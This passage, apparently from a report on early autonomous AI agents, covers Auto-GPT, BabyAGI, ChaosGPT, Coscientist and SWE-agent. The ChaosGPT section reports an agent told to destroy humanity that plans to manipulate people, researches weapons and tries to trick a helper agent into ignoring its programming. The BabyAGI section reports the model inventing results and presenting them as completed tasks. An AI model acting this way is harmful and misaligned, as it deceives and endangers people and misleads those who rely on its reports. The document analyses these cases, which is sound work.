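Loops are harder to attribute to either the model or the framework, because the model proposes the repeated action but the framework can block it. Systems other than language models also fell into loops. In one household game, Yang and colleagues' specialised program went to the same shelf dozens of times in a row. GPT-4 also made mistakes in other frameworks. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tested GPT-4 in several agents of its own, one of which tried to use an invalid command, and the experimenters made getting stuck in repetitive behaviour one of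 their standard reasons for ending a run.

Frameworks now often interrupt agents that repeat themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a hard limit on steps, for example 50, and a check for repetition. The framework computes a short fingerprint of each tool call and its details, and interrupts the agent if two fingerprints match within a set number of steps. This catches an agent that keeps sending an identical search, but can miss one that changes a word each time. Researchers measured larger gains from later university-built frameworks, such as SWE-agent.

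### Later models and the later project

GAIA gives a rough measure of progress. *Eliza* (2025) lists an average score of 5% for Auto-GPT and 49% for the best agent in its comparison. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of 165 GAIA questions correctly. The two papers used different sets of questions, so small differences between their scores mean little, but this can't explain the rise from 5%. All the models on the leaderboard date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more capable.

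The price also fell. The run with Claude Opus 4 cost $666, or about $4 a question. Another agent, built on OpenAI's small o4-mini model, scored 58.2% for about 44 cents a question. At the 15 cents a step assumed above for GPT-4 in 2023, that would have paid for about three steps of Auto-GPT.

Auto-GPT's old faults have become rarer but have not disappeared. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that agents frequently repeated the same wrong action, though it looked for loops with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, which were not the strongest models of their time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defined a loop as three or more consecutive identical tool calls, and found one in 12.4% of the runs of a model it calls Model F. In one case the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. Auto-GPT's memory was built to make up for limited context space. Larger context windows have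 eased that shortage, but *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) warns that models recall information less reliably as the window fills. An agent may then lose track of its earlier steps and make up an answer.

The project moved away from the single agent with an open-ended goal. At a 2023 conference, Richards and his colleagues were still aiming for an open-source generalist agent, according to AI Engineer's *The Future of Work* (2023). A dated copy of AutoGPT shows that on September 20, 2024, the developers reorganised the code around a new product, the AutoGPT Platform, and moved the original program into a folder named "classic". Users of the platform build a workflow from ready-made blocks and divide the work among specialised agents, so they decide in advance many of the steps that Auto-GPT had left to GPT-4.

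By June 2026, people could run the platform on their own computers or use a cloud version, according to legost.in's *AutoGPT*. Richards runs the company behind the platform. Anyone can still copy, change and sell the original agent under the MIT licence. The platform's licence lets businesses use the code internally but forbids them from offering a competing hosted service.

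## BabyAGI

BabyAGI was a 105-line script that kept a to-do list for an AI model and worked through it without stopping. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released it on April 2, 2023, three days after Auto-GPT appeared. About two weeks later, Latent Space's article *The Anatomy of Autonomy* reported that Auto-GPT had 7,300 lines.

### From startup founder to script

Nakajima ran an investment fund, Untapped Capital, and had never worked as a developer, though he had written small programs as a hobby since high school. After discovering OpenAI's API, he began to build one or two AI projects a week, first with no-code tools and then with code that ChatGPT wrote. BabyAGI was the 70th of these projects, he said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*.

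In March 2023, people on Twitter were asking ChatGPT to be their business co-founder and trying to grow $100 by following its instructions. They called this HustleGPT. Nakajima noticed that the humans only did what ChatGPT told them, and wondered whether he could leave the humans out. He gave himself a weekend to build a prototype of "an autonomous startup founder". He based it on his own working day, in which he started at the top of his task list, added tasks as they came up and reordered the list from time to time.

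His tweet about the prototype on March 26 drew more than a million views, VentureBeat reported. Two days later he shared a description in the form of a research paper, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, which GPT-4 had written from his code. A friend half-jokingly suggested the name BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities in every area.

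Nakajima then cut the program down so that others could build on it. The released file had 140 lines, including 22 blank lines and 13 comments. It did not use LangChain, the toolkit named in the paper's title. The GitHub record, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives the project's creation time as 00:40 UTC on April 3, which was the afternoon of April 2 in Seattle.

### The algorithm

The user supplied an objective, a first task and two API keys, one for OpenAI and one for the database company Pinecone. The script then ran this loop, in which MODEL stands for a request to OpenAI:

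```
list = [first task]
repeat forever:
    task    = take the first item off the list
    related = find up to 5 past tasks in the database
    result  = MODEL(objective, related, task)
    save result in the database, labelled with task
    new     = MODEL(objective, task, result, list)
    add new to the list
    list    = MODEL(objective, list)
```

In each round, BabyAGI sent the model three requests: first to perform the task, then to propose new tasks based on the result, and finally to put the whole list in order. Nakajima called the three functions that sent these requests "agents", but they differed mainly in their prompts.

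Auto-GPT prompted the model for one command at a time, whereas BabyAGI had the model write a plan and revise it after every task. LangChain thought this might suit long jobs better, citing what it described as anecdotal evidence that its own agents sometimes forgot their objective after a few steps.

The database was a vector store, which searched by embeddings, as Auto-GPT's long-term memory did. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program step by step, shows that after each task the program saved the text of the result, the result's embedding of 1,536 numbers and the name of the task. Before the next task, it searched for the five saved results closest to the objective.

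This was a weak form of memory. The search always used the same objective, so it favoured results that resembled the overall goal even when the current task needed something else. It also gave the model only the names of earlier tasks, not their results. Until the seventh round, there were at most five results to find, so the search returned all of them. Latent Space's article asks why everyone was using Pinecone "to store like 10 things in memory".

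### Three rounds of a weather report

LangChain's guide runs the loop for three rounds with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The first task is to make a to-do list.

| Round | Task | Model's result | Tasks then waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps, from checking the temperature to publishing the report | 5 |
| 2 | Gather data on the day's temperature range | A low of 55°F and a high of 68°F | 9 |
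| 3 | Check the current weather | 65°F and clear, with a range of 60 to 70°F | Not printed |

In each of the first two rounds, the program removed one task and the model added five. If the model adds *m* tasks in every round, the list has 1 + *n*(*m* − 1) tasks after *n* rounds. With five new tasks a round, the list would have 201 tasks after 50 rounds.

The prompts encouraged this growth. One was for creating new tasks after every result, and another included the instruction "Do not remove any tasks". Neither gave the model a way to declare the objective complete. The paper that GPT-4 wrote for Nakajima had already listed the danger that the system would create tasks faster than it completed them.

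The task of writing the weather report was third in line after the first round and eighth after the second, behind new tasks such as researching historical weather patterns and comparing the forecast with the historical average.

A reviewer at Tom's Hardware had similar trouble when he asked BabyAGI for five tutorials on Windows 11. It wrote the first, then replaced the entire list and began again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It never asked for approval and kept going until he pressed Ctrl+C. He expected it would otherwise have run until his OpenAI account was out of credit.

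### Pretending to execute

The program could not consult a weather service, so the model made up plausible values for all the temperatures in the table. In the third round, the model had a record of completing a task about the temperature range but not of the figures it had given, and it invented different ones. LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Kahn reported that Nakajima's original did not act on its responses either.

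The program treated any text the model returned as a completed task. *BabyAGI*, LangChain's guide to the JavaScript version, includes a sample run in which the model answered one task with a statement that it would look up the temperature online. The program saved that statement as the result and went on to the next task.

LangChain's *BabyAGI Notebook Example* includes a run with interstellar travel as the objective and "brush my teeth" as the first task. The model responded that the task was unrelated to the objective, then generated several relevant ones. In the third round, while designing a navigation system, it referred to completed work on protecting travellers from extreme gravity, though nobody had given it that task during the run. The model may have invented the work, or the database may still have held records from an earlier test, since the program reused any existing Pinecone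 index with the same name.

Nakajima also told BabyAGI to make as many paper clips as possible, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with that single goal consumes all the world's resources and wipes out humanity. According to Nakajima, the model called the objective dangerous and started by creating safety protocols. In his account this was only the first step of the plan, though Latent Space's article calls it a refusal. It is weak evidence of how the model would have behaved with a factory to run, because BabyAGI had no means of making paper clips. BabyAGI also had no means of carrying out the script's default objective, "Solve World Hunger", so it only produced a list of tasks such as setting up food banks and working with governments.

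### Other people's tools

Nakajima published the script and went back to running his fund. He recalled that by the end of the following week there were dozens of projects based on it, run by small teams of much better programmers. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, other developers soon gave BabyAGI the ability to write code, control robots, work on several tasks at once and create more agents. Some added moderation functions.

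LangChain replaced the part of the loop that carried out tasks, which its *BabyAGI with Tools* describes as "just an LLM which made stuff up", with an agent that can search the web. In the sample run, the agent found a real forecast of a 67°F high and a 1% chance of rain for Sunday, April 9, one week after Nakajima released his script.

Search made the facts more reliable but did not fix the planning. The agent made the same search for current conditions in all three rounds. After two rounds it had 18 tasks waiting, one of which was to include data from satellite images.

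The JavaScript guide includes a longer run, also with a search tool. The program searched twice for San Francisco's average wind speed over the past month and got 3.2 and 2.7 metres per second. Another task was to create a graph. The model had no tool for drawing one, so it wrote "A graph showing the temperature, wind speed, and humidity" as its result. In the next round it wrote that the forecast could be seen in the graph.

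LangChain's *Autonomous Agents* says that tools allow BabyAGI to "actually take actions", but the tools in these examples could only search and write to-do lists. E2B, a platform for AI agents, lists another version that could change the system it ran on by executing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It installed the app-building software Flutter on a Linux system, then created and launched an app. Its developer recommended running it in a virtual environment because it might damage the system. Kahn reported that by mid-April 2023, people were also posting videos of BabyAGI finding sales prospects for a business.

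Nakajima came to rely on such additions himself, and often used another developer's version because it was more stable than his own. Before a call with a large company, he would have an agent research its business units online and suggest three uses of language models for each. Writing the prompt took him about ten seconds and reading the answer thirty, compared with fifteen minutes to do the research himself. The agent's mistakes mattered little to him because he mentioned only the good ideas on the call. He advised companies to start with work they wished they had time for and to leave critical tasks to people.

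Yohei Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024. In its experimental successor, the model can write some of the program's tools. For example, if a user asks the program to email a sports score, it looks for existing functions that can do this and has the model write any that are missing.

### Replacing the model and the database

LangChain also made it easier to change the services BabyAGI depended on. In its version, the operator passes the model and the database to the program as settings, and can replace either by changing a few lines. The guide replaces Pinecone with FAISS, a free program that runs on the operator's own computer.

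LangChain's Pinecone version measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and its FAISS version used the straight-line distance between them. For embeddings *a* and *b* of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2(*a·b*), where *a·b* is the cosine, so both measures rank results in the same order. An operator could therefore switch databases without changing which results the program found.

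Replacing OpenAI took more work, because the program used OpenAI for both its text and its embeddings. Still, one developer got a modified BabyAGI to run fairly reliably on a laptop with a small version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. It ran more slowly than with OpenAI's models, and he had to limit the length of each request. An operator who lost access to OpenAI could therefore keep the same agent, though perhaps with a less capable model.

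### Autonomy first, tools later

BabyAGI never had a human approval step, while Auto-GPT had one that users could turn off. This did little harm in Nakajima's version, which could run up a bill but otherwise only wrote text. When other people added tools, the loop already ran unattended, so anyone who connected it to a shell had to add an approval step if they wanted one.

Nobody was responsible for checking the combination. The paper suggested a "security/safety agent" as a future improvement, but developers were free to leave it out. Nakajima accepted two outside contributions to his project and then stopped reviewing submissions. He recalled thinking, "I don't even understand the code that's being submitted", and let volunteers take over.

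OpenAI could not check it either, because the company no longer asked developers to register their applications. Nakajima could publish an autonomous loop, LangChain could add web search, and another programmer could add shell access, all without asking OpenAI.

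## ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT that an anonymous user instructed to destroy humanity. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from a video of about 25 minutes. A YouTube channel of the same name posted the video on April 5, 2023, six days after Richards released Auto-GPT. The program searched the web for weapons, failed to recruit a helper agent and wrote threatening messages for Twitter. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes and trends, the video had more than 119,000 views within a week.

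### What the operator did

The operator filled in the same fields as any other Auto-GPT user, naming the agent ChaosGPT and describing its role as "Destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". They set five goals, the most that Auto-GPT accepted. *ChaosGPT* (2023), a post on the discussion site Scanalyst, lists them as destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos and destruction, controlling people through manipulation, and becoming immortal. The operator then turned on continuous mode, so the program ran each command without waiting for approval.

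The operator wrote in the video's description that the program used OpenAI's official API, so it ran on an ordinary customer account. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies the model as GPT-3.5 without giving its evidence. Other coverage is less definite. Futurism mentions GPT-4 only in a quoted description of Auto-GPT. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) identifies the helper agent's model as GPT-3.5, but Auto-GPT normally used GPT-3.5 for helper agents even when GPT-4 ran the main agent. The Decoder may well be right, since many OpenAI customers could not yet use GPT-4 through the API.

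According to the Scanalyst post, people supplied only the name, description and goals, and the AI did everything else in the session on its own. That fairly describes the text on the screen, but somebody also had to install and modify the program, pay for the API, record the session and upload the video.

A person probably opened ChaosGPT's Twitter account, although the explainer video *Can GPT 4 Prompt Itself?* credits the agent with creating it. Futurism and The Decoder list the same four tools for the agent: browsing the web, reading and writing files, talking to other GPT agents and running code. A program that can run code could in principle sign up for a website, but neither outlet describes ChaosGPT doing so.

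It is also unclear how the program's messages reached Twitter, since neither list includes a command for posting them. The operator may have added one or copied the model's text into Twitter by hand. If they copied it by hand, a person carried out the only step that reached the outside world. According to Futurism, the account followed only OpenAI, which looks more like the operator's joke than part of the model's plan.

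### The run, step by step

The model's first reply followed Auto-GPT's usual format. Under "thoughts", it wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Under "reasoning", it wrote that this information would help it plan for chaos, dominance and eventually immortality. Its plan was to search Google for these weapons, write an article about the results, and design strategies for using the weapons. Under "criticism", it added that it would need help from other GPT agents.

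The search produced a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model identified it as the most destructive weapon ever detonated. According to Vice, the model then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. The account's first tweet, on April 5, described the bomb and included the question "what would happen if I got my hands on one?"

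According to The Decoder, the model connected the bomb to its other goals by concluding that it would need more power before it could have such a weapon, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people. It planned to stay within the law and start on Twitter by claiming that humanity was the most destructive and selfish creature on Earth. The claim was meant to stir people's emotions and win them over to the model's violent plans. The account's next tweet began, "Human beings are among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence." It also announced a commitment to eliminating them.

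A plan to wipe out humanity without breaking the law makes little sense. The model seems to have combined the villain the operator described with the caution it learned in training, so its output is weak evidence that it had a stable goal.

The main agent also started a helper agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main agent planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming, but this did not work, so the main agent went back to running Google searches on its own.

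If The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 was both the main agent, which wrote plans for mass destruction, and the helper, which declined to research weapons. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the text in the two conversations or from chance, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. A model may be less likely to refuse a harmful goal when it is one part of a long technical prompt like Auto-GPT's, but a single run is not enough to establish this.

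The program kept running after the helper refused. Auto-GPT passed the refusal back to the main agent as the result of a command, and the main agent proposed a different command.

According to reports at the time, ChaosGPT's operator used the official API and typed the goals into Auto-GPT's goal prompt. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the project as having "bypassed the AI's safety filters", which is too strong if it means the operator broke or disabled something. The helper's refusal suggests that OpenAI's safety training still had some effect.

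After the first video, ChaosGPT's account began trying to recruit internet personalities on April 9, according to Know Your Meme. By mid-April, the program was responding to comments on its Twitter feed and using Google to research ways to manipulate humans.

The account had 19 followers when Vice first reported on it and 9,778, including the investor Marc Andreessen, by the time of the Scanalyst post. The model had aimed to gain followers, but it probably caused little of the increase. Vice and the gaming site Dexerto had published articles about the account in the meantime, and many people presumably followed it for amusement.

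### OpenAI's rules in spring 2023

OpenAI had stopped reviewing and registering applications by then, so the operator did not have to describe ChaosGPT to the company. But OpenAI still required the operator to accept its terms of use, dated March 14. These made customers responsible for all activity under their credentials and for both their input and the model's output (OpenAI, 2023), so the operator could not have blamed the program for a breach.

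The terms also made two other documents binding: the usage policy, which listed forbidden uses of the models, and the sharing policy, which covered people who published or demonstrated a model's output. The usage policy dated February 15, 2023, names broad categories. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) and *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quote more detailed wording from OpenAI under matching headings.

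| Rule | ChaosGPT's conduct | Plausibly broken? |
|---|---|---|
| No content that promotes or glorifies violence | A tweet in favour of eliminating humanity | Yes |
| No activity with a high risk of physical harm, such as weapons development | Web searches about a bomb from 1961 | No |
| No disinformation, spam or coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Openly hostile tweets from one account | Probably not |
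| Automated systems must disclose that they are AI | An account with "GPT" in its name | Probably not |
| People who share output must put their own or their company's name to it | An anonymous operator | Yes |
| People who share output must first review each piece by hand | Unknown | Only if the program posted its own tweets |

The ban on violent content is the clearest of these. The operator could have called the tweets satire, but the wording quoted in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* has no exception for jokes. The rule also covered hatred based on identity, but that part fits a threat against all humans less well.

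It is less clear that ChaosGPT broke the other content rules. It read about a famous weapon but did nothing to develop one. One of its goals was to control people through manipulation, but it told those people what it intended to do. "Coordinated inauthentic behaviour" usually means a group of accounts that hide who runs them or pretend to be independent of each other. The ChaosGPT account hid its operator, but it was a single account and did not pretend to be an ordinary member of the public.

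The usage policy required automated systems to disclose to users that they were interacting with an AI, but it did not specify how. An account called ChaosGPT that discussed its plans for "human beings" is unlikely to have fooled many readers, though on a strict reading the operator might have needed to state explicitly that it was an AI. OpenAI later dropped the requirement for cases where it is "obvious from the context" that the system is an AI.

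OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* came closest to requiring human supervision. In it, OpenAI asked people to "Manually review each generation before sharing or while streaming", to attribute the content to themselves or their company, and to label it as AI-generated in a way nobody could reasonably miss. OpenAI also told them not to share anything that might offend others. An operator who pasted the tweets into Twitter had presumably read them first, but nobody would have reviewed them beforehand if the program posted them in continuous mode.

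This rule covered only publication, however, and most of what ChaosGPT did involved no publishing. It could search the web, save files, run code and start helper agents for as long as the operator paid, with nobody reading its output. Keeping the whole run private would have avoided the problems under the sharing policy without making the agent any less autonomous.

OpenAI's rules did not forbid autonomous operation itself. They set no limit on the number of steps and did not require a person to approve each action. They did require human review in a few professional settings, such as tailored legal advice, which the usage policy forbade unless a qualified person had reviewed the information. The terms also advised customers to check the accuracy of output "as appropriate", including by human review. OpenAI's free filter for harmful content was optional.

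These gaps reflect what AI companies were worried about when they wrote the rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes joint advice from 2022 by the language model companies OpenAI, AI21 and Cohere. They recommended usage guidelines that prohibit harm "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (faking public support), all of which a person can do with text alone.

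### How it ended

Twitter suspended the ChaosGPT account around April 20, 2023, about two weeks after its first tweet. The agent lost its audience, but the operator still had the program, the saved files and the API key, and could have kept running the searches or opened another account.

The program may already have stopped by then. In a thread titled *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's forum, one user doubted that it was running at all. The user described it as "basically just an instance of AutoGPT", which would stop whenever somebody switched off the laptop. By the same reasoning, anyone else could start another instance.

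No action or comment by OpenAI is on record, though the company had the means to act. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI warning, temporarily suspending or, in severe cases, banning users who repeatedly submitted forbidden content. ChaosGPT should have been easy to find. Auto-GPT's prompt included the agent's goals, so OpenAI's computers would have repeatedly received the instruction to destroy humanity. Anyone at the company who saw the press coverage could also have searched the logs for the agent's name.

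OpenAI had reasons to leave ChaosGPT alone. Many harmless requests, such as those for film scripts, mention the destruction of humanity, and two tweets were minor compared with organised fraud. OpenAI may also have acted without announcing it, for example by warning the customer or closing the account. Even if it did nothing at first, its terms allowed it to enforce the rules later.

In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. SiliconANGLE (2024) called this the first time OpenAI had acted against a developer for breaking its misuse rules. That is wrong, since OpenAI had cut off Rohrer's Project December in 2021, but the claim is a little more evidence that reporters knew of no action against ChaosGPT's operator. Dean.Bot had a disclaimer and only talked to voters. OpenAI objected to it because the usage policies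 disallowed political campaigning and impersonating a real person without consent.

### A joke, a warning or a precedent

Many people found ChaosGPT funny. Somebody posted the video in Auto-GPT's Discord community with the comment "This is not funny". Vice's reporter disagreed, at least for the time being, pointing out that the agent could do little more than use Google and tweet. Futurism found it refreshing that the program fell so short, and thought the human motives behind it were more worrying than anything the AI had accomplished.

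The operator could have run ChaosGPT without believing that it might succeed. According to a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* (2023), the most common trial task among people streaming Auto-GPT on Discord was to make paper clips, a reference to the thought experiment that Nakajima had also tried on BabyAGI. Some early users evidently enjoyed acting out stories about AI disasters. ChaosGPT's goals read like another such story, so the case is poor evidence that people seriously planning violence were turning to agents.

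Others treated it as a warning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the agent could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread, but says it gave "a glimpse into the risks" that more advanced systems could soon pose. *Can GPT 4 Prompt Itself?* draws the lesson that providers should test a model's safety before selling access to it.

Mowshowitz thought it was good that people were building agents while the models were still weak. He wanted to avoid what he called an "agent overhang", in which models become much more capable before anyone tries to turn them into agents. Someone would then write the missing software, and very capable agents would appear all at once. With weak agents, people could discover the problems earlier and with less harm. His argument assumes that someone was always going to build agents, and Mowshowitz argued that Auto-GPT had proved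 this.

One reader called this "really bad reasoning". The reader argued that before Auto-GPT, people could have cited the absence of such programs as evidence that restraint was working. No one had seriously tried to prevent them either, for example by campaigning for a ban. The objection has some merit, but restraint would have been hard to maintain. Nakajima wrote his prototype of BabyAGI in a weekend, and a single person could publish a program that thousands could copy.

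The same argument applies to goals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* used ChaosGPT to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse": if somebody builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask it to do so. Suppose that *n* people have access to such a system and that each has an independent probability *p* of giving it a destructive goal. The chance that at least one of them does is

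1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in 10,000 and *n* is 50,000, about the size of Auto-GPT's Discord community in its first weeks, the chance is more than 99%. ChaosGPT showed within a week of Auto-GPT's release that *p* was not zero. It was not enough to determine the value of *p*, and far more people may be willing to give such a goal to a harmless program than to a dangerous one.

ChaosGPT changed how some people thought about AI risk. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an essay about turning language models into agents, called the episode alarming even though the agent was "too stupid to get very far". One reader commented that they were "absolutely floored". They had been imagining complicated ways an AI might develop harmful goals and hide them from its makers, and now expected "some idiot" to just tell a future version to destroy the world.

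ChaosGPT is a much less useful example of how agents might cause harm while pursuing an innocent goal, because its operator explicitly asked for destruction. Mowshowitz expected some users to give well-meant instructions, such as ending world hunger, that an agent might carry out in a catastrophic way. A commenter thought this would require the model to misunderstand the instruction badly, and asked GPT-3 four times whether an AI assistant that ended cancer by killing all life on Earth had satisfied a request to end cancer. Two of the four answers were technically yes. Another reader asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 the same question, then had it reduce its four answers to yes or no, and got "no" each time. These eight answers are too few to settle anything.

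ChaosGPT's failure also does not show that OpenAI could control agents like it. The helper's refusal was the only known OpenAI measure that got in its way, and the main agent worked around it with another Google search. The user on OpenAI's forum was not scared, because most critical systems had passwords and the AI had no special ability to break in. That reasoning depended on how weak the models available in April 2023 were.

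## Coscientist and SWE-agent: tools built by university researchers

In April 2023, the month BabyAGI and ChaosGPT appeared, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes at Carnegie Mellon University described an agent that could plan chemistry experiments and operate the equipment to run them. Their paper, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), also discussed the dangers of such systems and proposed measures against misuse. A fuller account of the agent, by then called Coscientist, appeared in *Nature* that December. In 2024, a group at Princeton University built SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, and measured how much better the same model performed with it than without it.

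### How Coscientist worked

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues built Coscientist around the Planner, a module that was an ordinary GPT-4 conversation (*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, 2023). A chemist typed a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". The Planner's prompt described four commands it could use, and Coscientist returned the result of each command as a new message in the conversation.

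With GOOGLE, the Planner passed a question to a second language model, which wrote search queries, read web pages and returned an answer. PYTHON ran calculations inside a container, an isolated environment that protected the user's computer from the model's code. DOCUMENTATION retrieved instructions for operating equipment. EXPERIMENT ran the finished code on that equipment, or wrote a procedure for a person to follow. If the code failed, the Planner could read the error and correct the code.

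The documentation module made up for gaps in GPT-4's training. It searched a robot's manual using embeddings, as Auto-GPT searched its long-term memory. The researchers also connected Coscientist to Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely using the lab's own programming language. GPT-4 had not learned the language in training, but it wrote working code after the module supplied the instructions.

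### From coloured water to chemical reactions

The researchers tested the effect of web search alone by asking several models how to make seven common compounds. They graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. Every model without web access, including GPT-4, got ibuprofen wrong. GPT-4 with the search module narrowly passed for ibuprofen and got full marks for four other compounds, including aspirin, but it did worse than some models without search on two simple compounds. The researchers acknowledged that their grading was subjective.

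They then connected the Planner to a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between small wells in a plastic plate. The Planner wrote correct instructions for simple patterns, such as colouring every other row. In a harder exercise, it had to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid. It took samples, requested measurements of how they absorbed light and wrote code to interpret the results, but it needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light.

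At the remote laboratory, Coscientist's code for analysing a caffeine sample ran without errors, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample. An agent that sees only text and data files can easily miss such a fault.

In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules using a palladium catalyst. The researchers supplied a plate of ingredients, only some of which suited each reaction. Coscientist looked up the reactions online, using Wikipedia about half the time, then chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot.

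The program used the wrong name for a function of the robot's heating and shaking unit, which had come out after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the manual, corrected the name and ran the program successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could learn from results. In each of up to 20 rounds, it chose reaction conditions and received the yield from a table of past experiments. They scored each choice by its normalised advantage:

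(yield − average yield) / (best possible yield − average yield).

A random choice scores 0 on average and the best choice scores 1. GPT-4's scores rose over the rounds, and it did better than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for such problems. GPT-3.5 mostly failed because it could not keep to the required answer format. The researchers did not know whether GPT-4 had seen the tables in training, but thought its first guesses would have been better if it had.

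OpenAI had once warned developers about connecting a model to motors, but by 2023 it no longer reviewed applications. The researchers therefore decided for themselves which machines GPT-4 could operate and which chemicals it could use.

They also decided what precautions to take. They briefly studied how people might misuse Coscientist, and said they would withhold the full code, data and prompts until the United States regulated AI in science. Withholding them was a modest safeguard, because they released a simpler version and noted that others could reproduce the results with existing agent frameworks.

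### An interface for a model

Coscientist showed that outsiders could give GPT-4 new kinds of tools, but most of its tests did not compare the model with and without them. SWE-agent's developers made that comparison on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a GitHub issue, such as a bug report, and the project's code. It passes if its changes satisfy the project's tests. Researchers often use two smaller sets, SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 that human programmers checked for clarity and fairness.

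*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) started from the idea that language models, like people, need software designed for them. An agent can work on a project through the Linux shell, typing commands to list, read and change files. But the shell has no simple command for replacing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it often gives no response when a change succeeds. A search can return pages of irrelevant matches, which take up space in the context window.

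SWE-agent kept the shell and added a small set of commands:

- Three search commands find files by name or text. If there are more than 50 matches, the agent gets a suggestion to search more narrowly instead of a list.
- A viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines of a file at a time, and the agent can scroll or jump to a line.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. A syntax checker discards any edit that would break the code, and the agent sees the error and tries again.

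The framework also shortened all but the last five results to one line each. When a command produced no output, the framework sent the agent a message confirming that the command had run successfully.

### The rise to 12 per cent

The researchers compared SWE-agent with two simpler setups. In one, a search program selected relevant files and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fix in a single reply, without being able to run any code. In the other, the model worked in a loop with only the ordinary shell.

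| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| Loop with the shell | Not tested | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% |

On the full test, the same model solved about 30 problems (1.31%) in single replies and 286 (12.47%) with SWE-agent. That is about 9.5 times as many, a gain of 11.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also compare their result with a previous best of 3.8%, but that score came from a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. SWE-agent raised that model's score from 3.79% to 10.46%, a 2.8-fold increase.

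The ratio shows how badly a simple test can underestimate a model. Testing GPT-4 Turbo only in single replies would have put its success rate at about a tenth of what outsiders achieved with the same weights. The gain in percentage points shows how much more work the agent could do. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is also tenfold, but would hardly matter to a programmer. Even with SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo failed on seven problems out of eight.

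Ratios also shrink as models improve. If a model already solves 80% of a test, a new framework that eliminates every failure would raise its score by a factor of only 1.25.

Much of the gain came from the loop itself. On SWE-bench Lite, letting GPT-4 Turbo use the shell added 8.3 points, and SWE-agent's special commands and context management added another 7. The paper's introduction gives a larger advantage of 10.7 points over the shell, but that figure compares SWE-agent, which had seen a worked example, with a shell agent that had not. SWE-agent's average API bill for each problem solved on the full test was $1.59, compared with $0.13 for single replies.

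### Removing one part at a time

To find out which features helped, the researchers changed one at a time and ran SWE-bench Lite again. The complete SWE-agent scored 18.0%.

| Change to SWE-agent | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | 6.0 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 5.3 |
| Viewer shows only 30 lines | 14.3% | 3.7 |
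| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Full history in every request | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
| No worked example | 16.3% | 1.7 |

One point is only three problems, so chance could explain the smaller losses. The larger losses show that a tool can do more harm than good. Showing search results one at a time, as many programs do for people, worked worse than having no search commands. The model tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or context.

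Editing mattered most because mistakes accumulated. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. The syntax checker kept edits with syntax errors out of the file, but it did not help the model diagnose the bug. In about half of the failures on SWE-bench Lite, the agent submitted a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and better commands might not have prevented these failures.

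### Gains without retraining

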